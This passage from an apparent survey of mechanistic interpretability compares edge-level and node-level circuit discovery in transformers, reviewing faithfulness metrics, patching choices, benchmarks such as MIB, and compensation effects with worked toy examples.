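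Chen and colleagues use ACDC to find circuits in the resulting graph, one for every ten text samples. To isolate a skill, such as induction, they repeat the search on two altered versions of each text. One keeps only the last token, and the other keeps the background of the text but removes the skill. They assign a path to the skill if it often appears in the circuits for the original text but not in those for either altered version.

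When Chen and colleagues removed the skill's paths from the circuits, the model almost never produced its original token, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This supports their choice of paths, but random paths are a weak comparison because the skill's paths had to appear often in the circuits to qualify. Equally common paths from outside the skill would have been a better control. The researchers also found that the paths for induction include those for the simpler previous-token skill, which agrees with the usual account of induction heads.

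### A circuit for a single prompt

Averaging an edge's scores over prompts can hide its effect, as summing over positions can. An edge that matters for one prompt may have little effect on the others, which makes its average score low. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, look for the edges that produce a model's answer to a single prompt. They use the ordinary graph of attention heads and MLPs, so their method distinguishes an edge's uses on different prompts but not at different positions or for different features.

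Such circuits were hard to find with existing scores. In GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits that EAP-IG found for single indirect-object prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit of the same size for the whole task recovered about 65%. On multiple-choice questions about astronomy, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to do better than choosing edges at random. Wu and Barez attribute these results to noise in the gradients, which averaging over prompts would reduce, and to interactions between edges, which single-edge scores don't measure.

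The usual measure of faithfulness also became unstable. It divides the performance that the circuit recovers by the difference between the model's performance on the reference and counterfactual inputs. For a single question, this difference can be very small. In one example, the model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on its counterfactual, and the circuit scored 0.10. The usual measure gives this circuit 2.15, although it misses the model's score by more than the whole difference between the two inputs. Wu and Barez use a measure that penalises errors in both directions:

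NDF = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − model on the counterfactual input|, 1).

It is 1 when the circuit matches the model and can't fall below 0. In the example, it is 0.

They also noticed that when EAP-IG failed on a prompt, it sometimes found a small and faithful circuit from a paraphrase of that prompt. Their solution, best-of-N sampling, generates several candidate circuits and keeps the one that best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original prompt. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, circuits with about 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total) recovered roughly 60% of the model's performance on average.

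Small circuits did exist, so the earlier failures came at least partly from the search method. But choosing the best of several candidates on the same prompt used for evaluation makes the result look better than a typical candidate would. The measure also compares only one number per prompt, which different sets of edges could match for different reasons. Testing the selected circuit on new paraphrases would help show whether its edges carry the computation or only happen to give the right score.

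## Tests of what edge-level circuits show, 2024–2026

A circuit made of edges describes how attention heads work together, which a list of important heads leaves open. It also implies that the network can do without the connections left out of the circuit. Researchers test this by patching everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the original behaviour remains. From 2024 on, several groups examined how stable this test is and whether edge circuits do better on it than node circuits.

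### One circuit, many scores

An edge-level circuit needs to be tested by patching edges. In the small network, the edge-deleting algorithm ACDC kept the single path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y, which passes through all five nodes. No nodes lie outside this circuit, so a test that patches only outside nodes leaves the output at 12 and gives the circuit a perfect score. If we instead patch the two edges outside it, the output is 22, and the circuit explains only 67%.

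Wang and colleagues had drawn their indirect-object circuit with edges but tested it with nodes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test in several ways. They list six choices that an experimenter has to make:

| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| units of the graph | heads and MLPs; separate query, key and value inputs; neurons; features |
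| what the patch replaces | a node, an edge, or a whole path from input to output |
| replacement value | the value from another prompt, an average, zero, or noise |
| token positions | all of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| direction | disrupt a run on the reference input, or restore a run on the counterfactual input |
| what gets patched | the circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

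The original test, which used averages and took token positions into account, gave a score of 87%. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues patched edges instead of nodes. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, which patched edges and specified token positions, had a median well over 100%. A higher score after cutting more connections suggests that some of the omitted connections work against the right answer, so the circuit favors "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

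Patching in values from a single other prompt gave lower scores than patching in averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Patching at every token position also gave lower scores than patching according to the positions specified in the circuit. Depending on the combination of choices, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores the other way round. The circuit matches the model on average but not on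 many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found some prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive. For one that completes Python documentation, edge patches with averages gave much better scores than edge patches with values from another prompt. For one that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, the choice between the two replacement values changed the accuracy dramatically. Averages remove the information about the athlete, so the model with everything patched guesses and is right about a third of the time. Values from another prompt always come from an athlete in a different sport, so they push the model towards a wrong answer. With these values, the circuit's accuracy was 0%. (The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to locate where the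 model recalls the fact, not to find everything it needs, so the score doesn't refute them.)

Miller and colleagues also explain why ACDC had seemed to fail on small compiled transformers when it used values from another prompt. One of these models computes, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". An attention head reads the position of each token directly from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching that edge from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing it with zero destroys the information. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit when edges are replaced with zero, but not when they are patched from another prompt. Conmy and colleagues had judged the results of both methods against the circuit for zeros. When judged against the correct circuit for the method used, ACDC and edge-based versions of two other algorithms recovered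 it perfectly.

The replacement value helps determine which task a circuit has to perform, so a circuit has no single true faithfulness score. In Miller and colleagues' example of indirect objects, replacing activations with zeros tests for everything the model needs to name "Mary", including the decision to output a name at all, while replacing them with averages over similar prompts tests only how the model chooses between names. They do consider it settled that circuits made of edges should be tested with edge patches, and that circuits with token positions should be tested at those positions.

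### How much of an effect comes from the replacement

A patch both removes and inserts information. Li and Janson call the removal deletion and the insertion spoofing. Spoofing can make the model process its input as if it were a different one, or give it a combination of information that never occurred in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace a component's value with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. They call this optimal ablation and find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's average value.

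Suppose the small network's input x is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and we replace A. The correct output is 12 or 42. The best constant for A is about 4.72, which always gives an output of 27 and an average squared error of 225. Replacing A with its average value, 4.5, gives an error of 230. Using A's value from a randomly drawn input gives 450, because half the time the network produces the other input's answer. Setting A to zero gives 954. All four replacements remove all information about x, so any error above 225 comes from the values they insert.

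Li and Janson ran this comparison on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. The middle column below shows the size of the optimal effect relative to each of the other effects, for the median component. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, which differ from the originals only in the names they contain.

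| Replacement value | Optimal effect as a share of this effect | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| value from another prompt of the same task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| average over matched prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| value from the matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

When a component's value was replaced with one from another prompt of the task, more than four fifths of the typical measured effect came from the replacement value itself rather than from the loss of information. When the value came from the matched prompt, the measured effect was close to the optimal one. This may be partly because a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so its values still carry some information about the original. The measurements were made on whole components,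 so they show how much the choice of replacement matters, but not whether edges are more sensitive to it than nodes.

### A common benchmark for nodes and edges

Scores depend on the details of the test, so methods can only be compared under the same test. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the prompts, counterfactual inputs, models and measures. Its circuit track has four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A separate small model is trained to implement a known circuit, so the circuit a method finds can be checked against the correct one.

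For a circuit C, let m(C) be the logit difference with everything outside C patched, m(N) the full model's logit difference, and m(∅) the one with everything patched. Faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Researchers had used this number for two purposes, to find parts that improve performance and to find all the parts that affect it. Mueller and colleagues separate these purposes. They evaluate circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculate two areas:

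circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f dk
circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f| dk,

where k is the proportion of edges in the circuit. A high CPR means that the circuits perform well. A CMD of 0 means that they behave like the model at every size. If f were 0.5 over half the range and 1.5 over the other half, the CPR would be 1, the same as for perfect circuits, but the CMD would be 0.5.

The distinction matters because scores far from 1 are common. *MIB* reports such scores, and so does *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which gives a faithfulness of 3.48 for one feature circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. CPR rewards the first circuit, although a circuit that outperforms its model more than threefold describes the model poorly.

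To compare nodes with edges, Mueller and colleagues count each node as all the edges that leave it. The table shows the CMD (lower is better) for gradient-based scores of nodes and edges, with and without averaging the gradient between the two inputs.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Llama | Colour questions, Gemma | Harder science questions, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
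| random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| nodes, one gradient | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| nodes, averaged gradient | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| edges, one gradient | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| edges, averaged gradient | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Edges do far better in every column, but partly because the benchmark measures a circuit's size in edges and counts a node as all its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 396 edges to later heads, 12 to MLPs and one to the output, which together make up more than 1% of the graph. An average node has about 207, so a node circuit with 20% of the edges has room for only about 31 of the 157 nodes, whereas an edge circuit of the same size can include some edges from every node. Mueller and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the poor results of nodes. The comparison shows that edges allow a sparser description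 of the behaviour, which is a gain if most of a node's edges don't matter, but it doesn't show that node methods pick the wrong nodes.

Mueller and colleagues' results on a model with a known circuit offer some evidence on that question. They measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the others, where 1 is a perfect score. With a single gradient, the edge-level method scored 0.73 and the node-level method 0.30. Averaging gradients removed most of the gap, with scores of 0.71 and 0.62.

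Patching every edge exactly, instead of estimating the effects, did best on indirect objects in GPT-2 but poorly in two other tests. In Qwen its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 when the effects were estimated with averaged gradients, and on the known circuit it scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Exact patching should have ranked edges best in every test if only their individual effects mattered. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it fell short because it is slow, so they had to use fewer examples, and because the effect of patching one edge may be a poor predictor of the effect of patching thousands together. But a method that learned a mask for all edges at once didn't come first either.

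Small circuits also count for very little in both areas. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges make up 1% of the range of k, while those with more than 20% make up 80%. A method that found nothing useful below 1% would lose only about 0.01. The benchmark therefore barely measures how well methods find circuits of a few dozen or a few hundred edges, which are the ones people can inspect.

### New entries, and a case where nodes won

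In a shared task later that year, three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team averaged the scores of several existing edge methods. In GPT-2, this raised the CPR on indirect objects to 2.43, from 1.85 for edges with averaged gradients. Another team removed edges that scored positive on some samples of a task and negative on others, then chose from the rest by optimisation instead of taking the highest scores. This usually gave circuits whose behaviour was close to the model's, but for colour questions in Llama the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for edges with a single gradient. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure.

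In their results, colour questions were an exception to the advantage of edges. Nodes with averaged gradients had the highest CPR of any method on this task in both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87), compared with 1.64 and 1.05 for edges with averaged gradients. But those node circuits had a CMD of 0.29 and 0.33, so they improved the answers without reproducing the model's behaviour, and the task's test set has only 50 questions. Nodes can be the better choice for finding components that help with a task, but these results still favour edges for explaining the model.

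The third team, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), scored whole paths in *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects). Their method passes a change along one path and keeps every other input to the path's nodes at its reference value. For the path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y in the small network, this gives the same change of 16 as the path intervention. To avoid testing every path, the search starts at the output and extends a partial path backwards only if its effect exceeds a threshold.

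This assumes that extending a partial path never increases its effect. The assumption fails when paths cancel. If f0(x) is close to −x, the edge from A to Y carries almost no change, so the search discards it and two complete paths that have large opposite effects. Discarding them may be harmless if the aim is to explain the output, but the search doesn't reliably find the strongest paths.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the method was among the best, with a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02. In Qwen, its CPR was 0.35 and its CMD 0.57, not much better than random edges. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too few paths in this deeper model. In a separate test with path removal, they recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit of Wang and colleagues but only 47.6% of its edges. The benchmark cannot evaluate paths directly, so the team had to convert each path's score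 into scores for its edges and add them up, which discards the information about which edges belong to the same path.

### Does a task have its own circuit?

A faithful circuit could still consist of components that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested this on the six tasks and five models from their comparison of EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP). For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half the examples. They then set these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

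They did this for whole heads and MLPs and again for individual MLP neurons, of which each model has 229,376 to 350,208. The table shows the results for both scoring methods. Recurrence is the median share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy, in percentage points, a model loses on a task when that task's own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed.

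| Units | Recurrence, EAP-IG | Recurrence, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Heads and MLPs recur from example to example, but removing one task's circuit harms other tasks almost as much as the task itself. For most tasks, removing these circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same types, so the small difference in harm isn't because the circuits are unimportant. Neurons are specific to their task, but few of them recur across examples.

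The circuits overlap mainly in their MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that one task's circuit didn't share with another's, the damage usually wasn't specific to that task either. Addition was an exception, since removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

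In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, although smaller units with a recognisable meaning might be expected to be both specific and consistent.

These circuits are sets of nodes, so the results don't show that edge-level circuits lack specificity. If every task needs an early MLP, removing it will harm every task, even if each task uses the MLP's output through a different later component. Cutting only the connection to one of those components could harm one task and leave the others intact. An edge-level version of the experiment would directly test whether identifying connections adds specificity. It might not, since the shared MLPs could also serve every task through the same connections. Until someone runs it, the study is mainly a reason not to treat a faithful list of components as an explanation of one particular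 task.

### Two versions of the same value

The main objection to single-use interventions, raised in the background section, is that they give different components contradictory versions of one value. When we patch only f1's use of A, for example, Y receives 36 and 3, but on every real input f1's output is the square of A. An edge patch therefore measures how Y responds to a combination of values that never occurs when the network runs normally.

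This can make the result meaningless. Write u for f1's output and v for the directly used A, and change the last step to

Y = u + v + 100(u − v²).

On every input, u equals v², so the new term is zero and the network still outputs 12 and 42. But patching f1's use of A now gives 2,739 instead of 39, and patching the direct use gives −2,685 instead of 15. Both effects come almost entirely from the new term, which doesn't change the output on any real input. Ordinary training doesn't prevent a network from acquiring such a term, because the term is always zero on the training data. The two effects, 2,727 and −2,697, still add up to the node effect of 30, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the problem.

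One reply is that node patches mix runs too. If we patch the node f1 with its counterfactual output, Y receives the same pair, 36 and 3, and the output is again 2,739. Only a node that carries all of the input's influence, such as A, can be patched without creating a mixture. The objection is strongest against edge patches at such a node, because patching the whole node would avoid the mixture. Elsewhere, it applies to most patching experiments.

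The other reply is to choose inputs that differ in only one respect. Li and Janson's measurements support this for single components, where values from matched prompts had effects much closer to the optimal ones than values from other prompts did. For whole circuits, however, they report that matched prompts caused a much larger loss than optimal constants. Tests that patch thousands of edges at once therefore call for more caution than tests that patch one.

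Matching the inputs can't remove the conflict, because they must still differ in whatever the experimenter is studying. In the example, raising A only slightly for f1, from 3 to 3.3, should change the output by 1.89, but the extra term adds another 189. The available measurements compare replacement values, not node patches with edge patches, so they don't show whether edge patches are affected more. Large opposite effects of two uses are especially suspect, because they could mean that the uses really oppose each other on every input, or only that the component reading them responds abnormally when they disagree.

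### When later layers compensate

Some networks partly repair the damage from a patch. Suppose a head contributes s = 10 to the logit of the right answer, and a later backup head contributes b = 0.8 · (10 − s), which is normally zero. Now we set s to 0:

| Patch | s as added to the output | Backup | Output | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| the head, for all readers | 0 | 8 | 8 | −2 |
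| only the output's use of the head | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| only the backup's use of the head | 10 | 8 | 18 | +8 |

The model loses 2 when the head is removed (the node effect), although the head normally supplies 10 through its direct edge. Both numbers are correct. A researcher who reports only the node effect may overlook a head that the model normally relies on. Reporting only the direct edge may lead them to greatly overestimate the effect of removing the head.

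Edge patches don't always avoid the problem. If patching an edge into the head reduces s to 0, the backup responds as usual and the output falls by only 2. The output falls by the full 10 only if the experimenter also freezes the backup, as Wang and colleagues did with all other heads. The compensation can be large. In GPT-2 small, removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, despite their large direct effect.

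Compensation can also inflate a circuit's score far above 1, because the output can include both a head's contribution and the backup's replacement for it. In the example, suppose the circuit includes the head but not the backup, and s is 0 on the counterfactual input. The test keeps s at 10 and patches the backup with its counterfactual value of 8, so the output is 18. The full model's output is 10, and the output with everything patched is 8. By the benchmark's formula, faithfulness is (18 − 8) / (10 − 8) = 5.

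Layer normalisation can compensate for a removed head even without a backup head. If a head adds 3 to the stream in one direction and the other components add 4 at right angles to it, the stream has length 5. When the stream is scaled to length 1, the other components' part is 0.8. Without the head, the length is 4 and their part becomes 1, an increase of 25%. Freezing the other heads' outputs doesn't prevent this, because only the scale changes.

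### When a node intervention is enough

Patching the node is the right way to measure a total effect. Someone who plans to remove or edit a head needs to know what the model will do afterwards, including any compensation and any harm to other tasks, and the effect of one edge doesn't show that. If a node carries all of the input's influence, patching it also avoids creating contradictory versions of the input, as with A in the network with the extra term.

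If a node has only one outgoing edge, intervening on the node or on the edge gives the same result. In GPT-2 small, the last MLP feeds only the output, and a head in the last layer feeds only that MLP and the output. A node in an earlier layer may still have only one edge that matters for a given task, but an experimenter has to test its other edges to know this.

The remaining reason is the amount of computation required. Patching the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time takes about 200 times as many runs as patching its nodes, and Mueller and colleagues could run exact edge patching only on their two smallest language models. Gradient estimates remove most of this difference, but they give less accurate effects for many more connections. Finding the important nodes first and examining only the edges between them takes less computation. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, so there are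 at most 26 · 25 / 2 · 3 = 975 edges from one head to another. However, the first step discards any node whose effects along different edges cancel out.
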